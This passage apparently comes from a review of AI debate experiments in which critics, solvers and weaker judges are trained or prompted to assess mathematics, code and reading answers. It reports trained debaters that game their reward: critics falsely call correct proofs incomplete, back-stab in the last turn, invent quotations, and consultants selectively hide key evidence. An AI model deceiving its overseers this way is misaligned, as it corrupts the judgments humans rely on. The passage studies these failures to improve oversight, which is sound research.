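The rebuttals were unclear. Alice also used bold text, capitals and accusations against Bob. In one example her solution was correct, and Bob asked the judge to look carefully at how she had differentiated a function, without identifying an error. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and correct. The judge sided with her, but neither debater had told it anything new. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement in judging a tentative sign that extra turns add value, but say the behaviour in the later turns is not what they had hoped for.

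### Knowing that an answer is wrong and persuading the judge

Bob's reward stopped rising early in the main runs. To test whether he had reached the limit of his ability, Kenton and colleagues trained him separately on solutions from an Alice that no longer changed, this time using the answer key. One version of Bob earned reward for correctly saying whether the solution was right. The other earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading what he wrote.

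The first Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well. The second improved only slowly, although he started from the same model and faced the same kind of problem. So a critic can learn to recognise a wrong answer much more readily than it learns to convince the judge that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its first assessment, and they leave the cause to future work.

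A third explanation is that Bob could tell that an answer was wrong without being able to say why, as Saunders and colleagues suspected of their model. A developer with a stubborn judge needs a better one, but a better judge will still have nothing specific to check if Bob can't locate the error.

The persuading Bob also had a broader job than a normal critic, because he had to defend Alice when she was right. The two versions' rewards aren't directly comparable either. Still, the trial suggests that asking a critic in private whether an answer is wrong is a poor test of what it can achieve in the debate.

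### A critic that called correct proofs incomplete

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, described in *Research update*, a progress report on training models through debate. Their solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and they used the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the debate, the solver proposed an answer, the critic attacked it, the solver replied, and the critic spoke last.

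The critic learned to attack every proposal in harsh, emotive language. It typically said that the solution was incomplete and failed "to meet the standard of a complete proof". It often began by saying that the proposal appeared correct, then reversed itself in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly and less severely when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

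These were false accusations of omission, which are easy to make. A judge can check a claimed error in line 4 by reading that line, but a claim that the proof is incomplete, with no further detail, gives the judge no line to check. The claim is also in a sense always true, since every written proof leaves some steps to the reader. To refute it, the solver would have to show that nothing important is missing anywhere. Requiring the critic to name the missing step would make the accusation checkable, but it would also silence a critic that correctly detects a gap without being able to locate it.

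Wells and colleagues trace the problem to their rules. The critic was rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, not for honesty, and it had the last word. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the solver shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would make debate robust or merely lead the critic to subtler tricks.

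The solver nevertheless became more accurate throughout training. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy was between those of a solver trained without a critic and one trained on the correct answers. The solver could improve because the training method compared eight attempts at the same question. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct attempts and 4% of wrong ones. A question with equal numbers of each has an average reward of 7%, so correct attempts still score above average and the solver learns to produce more of them. But someone who relied on the judge's verdict would see 90% of correct solutions rejected.

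Kenton and colleagues see their result as different in kind, because the judge in this study got worse and theirs did not. They point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, which left the critic few real errors to find. Length may also have contributed, since each statement in the Qwen debates could run to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words, several times DeepMind's longest limit. But the two studies also used different models, judges, problems and speaking orders, and Wells and colleagues' published plots come from a single random seed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the word limit.

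### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, tried to find out how much a more competitive critic adds, without training one. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge then gave every pair a score *J*(*a*, *c*), its probability that answer *a* was correct after it had read critique *c*. An ideal debate would choose the answer that does best against its harshest critique:

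max over *a* of min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*).

The researchers approximated training the debaters by generating several critiques of each answer, keeping the harshest, and then picking the answer that scored best after its critique. Generating more critiques imitates training the critic harder, and generating more answers does the same for the debater who answers.

On 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, adding an ordinary critic generally led to better answers. In programming, selecting answers by the judge's score alone had lowered accuracy, and adding the critic reversed this. Choosing the harshest of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference. Adding a rebuttal helped in programming and puzzles but hurt in formal proof. The gains in programming and puzzles were larger than those from giving the solver an equivalent amount of extra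 thinking.

The harshest critique may not help a developer choose between answers. Suppose answer X scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 after three critiques, and answer Y scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. X has the better average, but Y has the better worst case. The developer should choose Y if the 0.2 reflects a real flaw that the other two critiques missed, and X if it reflects a successful bluff. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the harshest had little effect except in programming debates with a rebuttal. This supports asking for several independent critiques before investing in a more aggressive critic.

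Harsher selection helped on five of ten programming questions, where the better critiques included a specific input on which the program failed. In one question, the solver had to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and guessed a formula. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and found that the formula seemed to match each time, but insisted that it must be wrong in general. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic said that for a centre with two points attached, the formula gives 6 but the correct value is 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

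The formula does fail there, but the correct value is 5. The first move reaches one of the points, and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The critic exposed a real flaw with a wrong calculation, and the judge accepted it completely. Specific claims are easier to check than vague ones, but they also persuade a judge that doesn't check them.

To save money, Sonnet was run without private reasoning in these experiments, so the critic had to reason in text the judge could read. It often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. Gould and colleagues report that by then the judge was very suspicious. DeepMind's Bob could discard false starts in private, which makes a short word limit much easier to work within. A developer who imposes a short limit without allowing private reasoning may cut the critic off before it reaches the real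 flaw.

The studies disagree on whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. Gould and colleagues found an ordinary prompted critic sufficient on most questions. But their method picks among existing answers to one question at a time, so it can't reproduce a solver that learns, over thousands of problems, which mistakes a fixed critic tends to miss. They acknowledge this and plan to compare their method with full training runs.

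### Missing steps and withheld facts

In a mathematics debate, the judge has the whole problem and the whole solution. Alice omits a piece of reasoning, which a capable judge can supply once someone says where to look, as happened with the value of *E*. In the earlier example of a program with 3 failed tests out of 40, the judge could not discover the failures by reasoning. It would have to trust Bob's account of them or see the log.

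The judge's ability to do the mathematics also protects it from being misled by false accusations. DeepMind's standard judge rejected the bluff about the logarithms by re-solving the problem. The weakened judge could not do this, so it is closer to a judge who lacks a fact, and Bob's invented quotations fooled it.

Alice also has little reason to hide anything in these problems, because she chooses her own answer and does best to give the correct one if she knows it. Most of her gaps are therefore oversights, not strategic omissions. DeepMind came closest to testing deliberate concealment in a trial where Alice was instructed to reach a wrong answer and disguise the mistake. At first she complied clumsily, in one case showing that her method produced no solution and then giving an answer anyway. Training soon led her to ignore the instructions and solve the problems, and her accuracy peaked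 at about the same level as before. This is a good result for training honest solvers, but Bob never practised against a skilled concealer. Kenton and colleagues call the trial a relatively mild test.

The study does support the narrower claim that a critic rewarded for finding gaps in visible reasoning will look for them, and can describe at least some of them in 100 words to a judge able to check. How often it does so is unknown, because Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts and Alice's accuracy, not the share of her errors that Bob correctly identified. The judge may have stayed accurate because Bob found the errors, or because reading any objection made it check the solution more carefully. Only the first effect would help in a debate about a withheld fact.

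## Whether the judge believes a late rebuttal

An opponent who fits the missing fact into the space allowed still has to convince the judge. Take the program that failed 3 of its 40 tests. Alice says it is ready for release and doesn't mention the failures, and the judge thinks there is a 70% chance that she is right. In the last turn, Bob says that three tests failed. The judge can respond badly in three ways:

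- The judge ignores Bob's statement and decides on the rest of the debate.
- The judge treats it as one more opinion, notes that the debaters disagree, and moves a little towards Bob.
- The judge accepts it without checking.

Accepting it leads to the right verdict here, but the judge would have reached the same verdict if Bob had made the failures up. Some invented figures illustrate the problem:

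| What the judge does | Belief in Alice after a true disclosure | Belief in Alice after a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores Bob | 70% | 70% |
| Treats his claim as one more opinion | 60% | 60% |
| Accepts his claim unchecked | 5% | 5% |
| Reads the test log | 5% | 70% |

Only the judge who reads the log responds differently to a true rebuttal than to a lie. A developer who tests a judge only with honest opponents can't tell whether the judge checks rebuttals or trusts them blindly.

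### Why a true disclosure can look like a false accusation

Two rebuttals from an experiment with human writers show how similar opposing rebuttals can look. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked about a science fiction story in which an alien ship carries off a group of people. The correct answer was that the ship mainly wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer named bounty hunters as the recipients instead.

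The writer attacking the correct answer called the argument for it deceptive for leaving out the masters' ill intent, and quoted a line comparing the passengers to snared rabbits. The writer attacking the wrong answer said the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's statement that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

In both rebuttals, the writer alleges a problem and quotes real text. The charge of ill intent is partly fair because the ship was a trap, but ill intent doesn't make the masters bounty hunters. The decisive fact is that no bounty hunters appear in the story. No quotation can prove this, so a judge has to search the story or trust the writer.

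A judge who can't check should consider how often Bob makes such claims when they are false. Suppose he reports failed tests in 90% of the cases where there were some. If he also invents failures for 10% of sound programs, the judge's belief in Alice should fall from 70% to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 21%.

If Bob invents failures for 90% of sound programs, the judge's confidence should stay at 70%. The judge is then right to ignore Bob, even when he is telling the truth. A critic that learns to attack every solution, as the critics in the mathematics experiments did, therefore gives a judge who can't verify its claims no reason to believe the true ones.

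### Model judges that check and model judges that summarise

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal examined what model judges do with an objection in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. Each debate had four stages:

1. A proposer wrote a solution.
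2. A critic read it and said whether it agreed, with reasons.
3. Both made further statements over two rounds. They spoke at the same time in each round, so neither had the last word.
4. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

The judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution, both in debate and in consultancy.

The game was not zero-sum. Both could win if the critic agreed with a correct solution, and a critic that attacked a correct solution could lose. The models were also following prompts and had not been trained to win debates. This critic therefore had much less incentive to invent flaws than DeepMind's did.

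Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying wrong ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is 41% because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate | Critic's objections that were false |
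|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 33% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero. The final column follows from the published counts of how often each critic disagreed with correct and with wrong solutions.

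Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted a solution in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates, and Opus 4.5 did so in 27.7% and 18.5%.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions, both of which they think must hold:

- The critic is better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
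- The judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to check, and doesn't merely summarise it as testimony.

In the three pairings that gained, the judge's score after reading the critic came within three points of the critic's own. In the other two, the critic had almost nothing to add because its own score was slightly below the lone judge's for gpt-oss and 0.7 points above it for the smaller Qwen pairing.

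To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and record whether the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the code or testing a rule against the examples. The percentages in the table cover correct verdicts only. No person checked the labels, so a difference of a few points means little, but the drop from 82% to 31% when gpt-oss could read a critic is much too large to dismiss.

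Five pairings are too few to prove the explanation, as the researchers acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the results can't show whether a judge that doesn't check would fail to benefit from a much better critic. The gpt-oss judge may also have had less to gain from a critic. It scored 79% when it saw only the solution, compared with 66% for Qwen3.5-35B. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a stronger judge and kept the same debates, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, almost entirely because the stronger judge scored higher than Qwen3.5-35B without a critic.

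When the withheld fact is something like the failed tests, the first condition is easy to meet, because Bob has read the log and the judge hasn't. The second can't be met unless someone shows the judge the log.

### What ignoring and checking look like in a transcript

In one programming debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic raised this case in its final statement but misreported the program's output as 0. The gpt-oss judge made a table of test inputs and wrongly wrote that the program had a special case that printed 1 for an input of 0. The judge rejected an earlier argument, never addressed the critic's final point, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

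A developer who saw only the judge's table would probably conclude that the judge had checked the program. To catch this failure, someone has to compare the supposed check with the code or have the judge run the program.

The larger Qwen judge did better on a task that required building a tree with a given number of points, whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the proposer's program accepted smaller requests. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs from the problem statement and accepted the program. When it read a critic's argument about the smallest possible total, it derived the limit itself and tried an impossible request that neither debater had tested, which the program failed.

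A critic's false objection can look as precise as a valid one. In one puzzle, a critic worked out the right rule and correctly predicted the proposer's row of numbers, but then misread a 6 in that row as a 7 and called the solution illegal. In a programming debate, a critic simulated correct code step by step but skipped a line that updated a counter, and so got the wrong output. In both debates, the proposer pointed out the mistake, but the critic repeated it.

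This kind of error was more common in programming debates than in puzzle debates. Critics rejected a correct solution in 3.0–10.7% of all programming debates and 0.8–1.7% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a wrong simulation of a program can fool a judge that doesn't run the program, whereas a made-up rule for a puzzle has to fit several visible examples.

### Telling the judge to verify

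The original judge prompt already contained four instructions to check, which is the obvious remedy for a judge that merely summarises. It told the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, require a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. To test the effect of these instructions, Elasky and colleagues removed all four and reran the judges on the same programming debates.

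| Judge | Format | Score with instructions | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 83.3% | 84.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 77.7% | 75.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 78.7% | 73.2% |

Without the instructions, the Qwen judge did better in consultancy and about equally well in debate. So half of debate's apparent advantage for this pairing came from instructions that hurt the judge in consultancy, and the researchers regard 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate of the gain. The gpt-oss judge did worse in debate without the instructions, but this may be partly because 13% of its debate verdicts were malformed, compared with less than 1% with them.

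Asking for a counterexample can also lead a judge to invent one. In one debate, both debaters accurately described a correct program, but the Qwen judge rejected it on the grounds that one line would overwrite the wrong entry in a list. The line directly above prevented this. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the instruction to construct an independent test encouraged the error.

Another way to make vague claims checkable is to let the judge ask questions between rounds. In preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, this had no significant effect on accuracy. That result may be weak evidence about withheld facts, because these judges could already see the whole problem and could not get new evidence by asking questions.

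The researchers also propose having the judge compare the proposer's way of looking at the problem with the critic's and name the strongest check that would decide between them. On the puzzles, at least 89% of the judges' wrong acceptances came from adopting the proposer's rule and checking the solution against it, which is the weakness this proposal targets. The researchers haven't tested it. They also recommend measuring whether the critic beats the lone judge on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on debate.

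### Whether later statements change the verdict

Removing the rebuttals from these debates made no measurable difference to the judges' scores. Elasky and colleagues also compared individual verdicts. In the three pairings where debate helped, 94–99% of the judge's verdicts were the same with and without the statements that followed the critic's opening.

The later statements may have added little because judges ignore late statements, or because the critic had already made its best objection in its opening and had little new to say. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it never included a decisive objection saved for the end. Later statements also added little in experiments with trained debaters and hidden texts, where the judge needed them more.

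Adding the later statements changed the verdict of the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, in 132 of 988 cases. It switched from rejection to acceptance in 104 cases and from acceptance to rejection in 28, so it became more favourable to the proposer. Its error rate changed by only 0.2 points because about as many of these switches were wrong as right.

Several years earlier, researchers had found that rebuttals helped human judges little. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) began with debates that had no rebuttals. Fourteen professional writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the right or a wrong answer to a question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. The 194 judges then had 90 seconds to search the story and choose between the two answers.

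On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had passed both of the researchers' plausibility tests. Judges answered 68.0% of these questions correctly with the story alone and 73.3% when they also saw the quotations from both sides. Adding the writers' arguments explaining the quotations didn't improve accuracy further, and judges who saw them answered 71.7% correctly.

Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Ignoring the arguments protects a judge from a deceptive writer, but it also means missing an honest writer's disclosure. The judges who ignored the arguments were neither more nor less accurate than those who used them.

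The researchers suspected that the arguments had not helped because neither writer could answer the other, so they added counter-arguments in the two-turn study. They also chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges answered once after reading the first arguments and again after reading the counter-arguments. A comparison group saw the story and the quotations but no arguments.

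| What judges saw | Correct at first judgment | Correct at second judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The counter-arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, even though about 90% of those for the correct answer clearly responded to the opposing argument and readers rated them 7.9 out of 10 on average. However, the judges could check the story themselves, so they needed an opponent less than they would have if the text had been hidden.

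Recording a judge's belief after each turn is a simple way to find out whether a rebuttal has any effect, but it needs a comparison group because judges may also improve with more time. In a second round, Parrish and colleagues paid judges more for declining to answer when unsure. The share of correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the counter-arguments, but it also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% among judges who saw no arguments and just had more time.

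### Whether it helps to speak first or last

Speaking last is never a disadvantage in feature debate, where the judge updates correctly on every fact, but it may be one with human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. Two models argued over which of two suspects was guilty. Each set the scene, made its case and then rebutted the other, so the model that spoke second also spoke last.

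Judges picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Having the last word did not make up for speaking second. The instructions may have contributed, because the researchers told each model to open with facts that favoured its own side. When the untruthful side went first, judges heard a selective account of the case and had to revise it later. People tend to keep relying on information after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect, and a debater who speaks first could benefit from that.

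The study doesn't establish that speaking order caused the difference. It used only four mystery stories. The truthful side always went first in two of them and second in the other two, so the two where it went first may just have been easier. The rules also barred new evidence from the rebuttals, so the result concerns late reinterpretations of known facts. Judges might respond more strongly to a fact they hadn't heard before.

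Older model judges favoured whoever spoke last. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge debates from a public website. They balanced the sample so that the last speaker had won the audience's vote half the time. GPT-3.5 chose the side supporting the motion in 61% of debates when that side spoke last, and in 33% when the opposing side did. GPT-4 had a similar tendency. The study counted the side the audience preferred as the correct winner, though that side may not have been right.

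Model judges may also favour an answer because of where it appears on the page, regardless of speaking order. According to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), some judges kept choosing answer A after the experimenters swapped the arguments for A and B. Weaker judges became less accurate as debates got longer, but GPT-4-Turbo did not.

Randomising the speaking order stops one side from having a permanent advantage, which matters in training, where a model might otherwise earn reward for its place in the order. But randomising doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable. If each order were used equally often, the judges of the detective stories would be right 52% of the time (the average of 63% and 41%), barely better than guessing.

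Running each question in both orders gives more information, since a verdict that changes with the order is a warning sign. The debaters need to argue again from the start each time. *When Order Matters* (2026), a study of models that debate among themselves, points out that a new order changes the debate itself, because each speaker responds to what came before. Rearranging a finished transcript tests only whether the judge favours a position on the page.

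Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest giving human judges checklists borrowed from courts and debating competitions. Before deciding, a judge would assess the evidence for each side, the logic, and how well each side answered the other. Nobody has yet tested this in their setting. They found that judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges who gave explanations. Directing judges towards such evidence might help, but the judges who cited it may just have been more careful readers.

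### Judges that give in too easily

Model judges can also accept a late challenge far too readily. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked eight language models multiple-choice questions, then challenged each model with a different answer, which was correct whenever the model's original answer was wrong. The original answers were correct in about half the cases, so a model that changed its answer indiscriminately would be no more accurate overall.

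The researchers presented the challenge in several ways. The table's last column shows the share of wrong answers the models corrected minus the share of correct answers they abandoned.

| How the challenge reached the model | Model adopted it | Net correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own answer, to compare | 43.6% | 24.6 |
| Later message with full reasoning | 56.1% | 21.1 |
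| Later message with only the answer, in formal wording | 24.1% | 15.2 |
| Later message reading "The answer should be" and a letter | 84.5% | 17.1 |

The two messages without reasoning contained the same information, but the blunt one made models abandon 75.7% of their correct answers, more than three times the rate for the formal one. The formal message also asked the model to consider its earlier analysis, which may explain part of the difference.

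Seven of the eight models, all except GPT-4o mini, were more likely to accept the same full argument as a later message than in a side-by-side comparison. In these tests the model was defending its own earlier answer to a user, while a debate judge has no answer of its own and hears from two rivals. The results still suggest that if a judge sides with whoever spoke last, a developer could put the late rebuttal next to the statement it attacks, in a fresh prompt, and ask which is better supported. Side-by-side comparison gave the best net correction of all the formats Kim and Khashabi tried.

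A plausible mistake can be more persuasive than a crude one. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers gave models probability problems along with a wrong suggestion. Some suggestions had no justification, some had a deliberately fallacious one written by the researchers, and some had the reasoning a capable model had produced when it got the problem wrong. The capable model's reasoning misled the models by far the most. A debater trained to win will tend to produce errors of that kind, so testing a judge with hand-written false accusations may make it look more careful than it is.

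Showing the judge the source addresses blind acceptance more directly than changing the wording does. The single-turn study offers some support for this, since quotations produced a gain of about five points. But those judges were also 4.2 points more likely to choose an answer for each extra quotation it had, so a judge may count quotations without reading them closely. For the failed tests, the judge would need the relevant part of the log, with enough context to check that Bob hadn't taken the three results from another program.

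Training a judge to resist unsupported claims may also make it less responsive to accurate ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines why models endorse a false claim when a user appears to believe it, and finds this closely connected to their useful ability to learn from new information in a prompt. Reducing sycophancy may therefore weaken that ability. A judge that no longer accepts Bob's inventions might also disregard his correct report of the failed tests.

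## What trained debaters did when the judge could not see the text

In hidden-text debate, the judge sees only the passages the debaters quote, whereas many of the judges described so far could check an objection against the program or the story. Software confirms that the quotations are genuine, but debaters can still mislead the judge by quoting only what suits their answer. Both debaters have read the whole text, so each is well placed to expose the other's omissions.

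### What a lone consultant can hide

Two experiments with debaters not trained by self-play show how much difference an opponent makes. Both used questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test on long texts. Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4 as well as the human debaters described earlier. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. To make it more persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another copy of the model rated most convincing.

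| Debaters and consultants | Judges | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Language model | 76% | 54% |

In the first study, adding an opponent raised judges' accuracy by ten points when people debated but did not raise it when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, which probably explains much of the difference. When a consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time if the consultant was human and 87% if it was GPT-4, which left less room for an opponent to help in GPT-4's case.

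Even a long selection of genuine quotations can mislead a judge if one side chose all of them. The human consultants misled judges this way while quoting about 402 characters of new text per round, more than the 362 that two human debaters quoted between them. Over a whole session, judges saw 5.8% of the story in consultancy and 3.5% in debate, yet they were right more often after debates.

Khan and colleagues examined every session in which a human judge picked the wrong answer. This happened in 22% of consultancies, and in 74% of those, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

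Judges were wrong in only 12% of debates. In 67% of those, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Often the story contained a decisive passage that the debater didn't use. Hidden evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 16% of all consultancies, and poor quotation by the honest side did so in about 8% of all debates. Having an opponent seems to have removed much of the problem, but far from all of it. Khan and colleagues looked only at wrong verdicts, so nobody knows how often the honest side missed the key passage and won anyway.

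The 22-point gap with a model judge exaggerates the benefit of an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues point out that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that always agreed with the consultant would be right half the time, because half the consultants defend wrong answers, and almost any format that presents both answers would do better.

To see what the model judge relied on, Khan and colleagues also varied whether debaters could quote the text, argue, or do both. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguments let the debater with the wrong answer explain the evidence away.

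### A first attempt at training

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters on this task. The debaters were versions of Claude 2, trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded whichever argument the judge preferred. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier Anthropic projects had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds.

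The debaters became more persuasive with training, but this didn't clearly make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Training the judge on the correct answers at the same time did help, raising its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments scored about 67%. The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training, but Radhakrishnan's informal reading of about 30 debates suggested that the debaters were learning to choose better evidence.

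One published transcript contains a clear case of misleading quotation. The question was where a man called Dan took his companion. The correct answer was a prison, and the alternative was a time machine factory. The debater defending the factory quoted a scene in which Dan looks up a company called Time, Incorporated and another in which he points out a roof to land on, but left out the moment when their craft passes through a barred door and Dan remarks that this is where people "do time".

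The other debater did quote the passage about the barred door. It couldn't have known that its opponent had left this out, and chose the passage as the best evidence for its own answer. But the software that checked quotations was strict enough to reject one for a harmless copying error, and it marked this one as unverified. The judge therefore saw the omitted fact, but had been told not to trust unverified quotations.

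### Training a small model by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report that training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. Each debate ran as follows:

1. Both debaters read the story, and each received one of two answers to defend.
2. They wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's.
3. Each read both openings and wrote a second speech, again at the same time as the other.
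4. The judge read all four speeches, with invalid quotations marked, and gave the probability that each answer was correct.

The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. It first learned to imitate transcripts from the two experiments above and then trained by self-play. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on the verdicts of the human judges in those experiments. Before this fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

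A debater's reward was the judge's final probability for its answer, as in the earlier examples with *p* and 1 − *p*.

To compare possible speeches, the researchers had one debater write two versions of its opening and continued the debate from each. In each continuation, the same debater wrote two versions of its second speech, which made four complete debates. They scored a second speech by the judge's final probability for its side, and an opening by the average of the two debates that contained it. Suppose opening X leads to probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, and opening Y to 0.50 and 0.30. X scores 0.65 and Y scores 0.40. Training then pushed the model to prefer X to Y with a probability of

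1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.65 − 0.40))) ≈ 0.85,

where 7 is a constant that sets how strongly the model responds to a difference in scores. (The method is a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The standard version would ignore how much better X was.)

Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way, without an opponent, and tested both kinds of model on 433 questions.

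| Effect of training | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the judge | Won 31% of debates before, 67% after | Convinced the judge 36% of the time before, about 50% after |
| Judge's accuracy | Rose by 4 points | No clear change |
| Quoted material | Rose by 96% | Fell by 70% |
| Correlation between win rates with this judge and with GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The debaters won more often by showing the judge more of the story, and their methods worked equally well on GPT-4o, which had not judged them in training. The consultants relied more on habits that appealed to one judge. By the end of training, 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first.

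The increase in quotation is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often debaters exposed omissions. Michael and colleagues' consultants quoted a great deal while hiding the passages that mattered. Some of the trained debaters' quotations were padding. In a debate about what a man wanted to ask his girlfriend, one debater ended both speeches with the same long passage about him kicking a broken lift.

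The fall among consultants is also uncertain, because it was barely significant and may partly reflect formatting. In one published transcript, the trained consultant put a sentence from the story in ordinary quotation marks, without the tags that would have shown the judge it was real.

### Independent cases and replies

Double consultancy, in which neither side sees the other's case, let Arnesen and colleagues separate the benefit of a second case from the benefit of replies. They also added ensembled consultancy, a format between single and double consultancy in which the judge assesses a consultant for each answer in separate sessions and the researchers average the results. All three formats used the same trained consultants.

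| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These figures are the judge's accuracy, averaged over models from different stages of training. A question counted as harder if, before self-play, the debater chose to defend the wrong answer when given the choice.

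The judge in single consultancy had to allow for omissions without help. It was told to "reason from absence" and reject an answer if a consultant defending the right answer would have had stronger arguments. This matches the advice in disclosure theory to be sceptical of silence, but the judge still scored nine points lower than in debate.

Ensembling recovered four of those points, even though the judge never saw the two cases together. Suppose the judge gives a consultant for answer A an 80% chance of being right and, in a separate session, gives a consultant for answer B a 65% chance. Judged separately, both consultants win, so one of the verdicts must be wrong. The second session implies a 35% chance for A, so A wins with an average of 57.5%. The judge trusted both consultants too much, but averaging largely cancelled the errors.

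Reading the two cases together added another three points. The judge could now compare the evidence for A with the evidence for B, but neither side had replied to the other. So seven of the nine points came from formats without replies.

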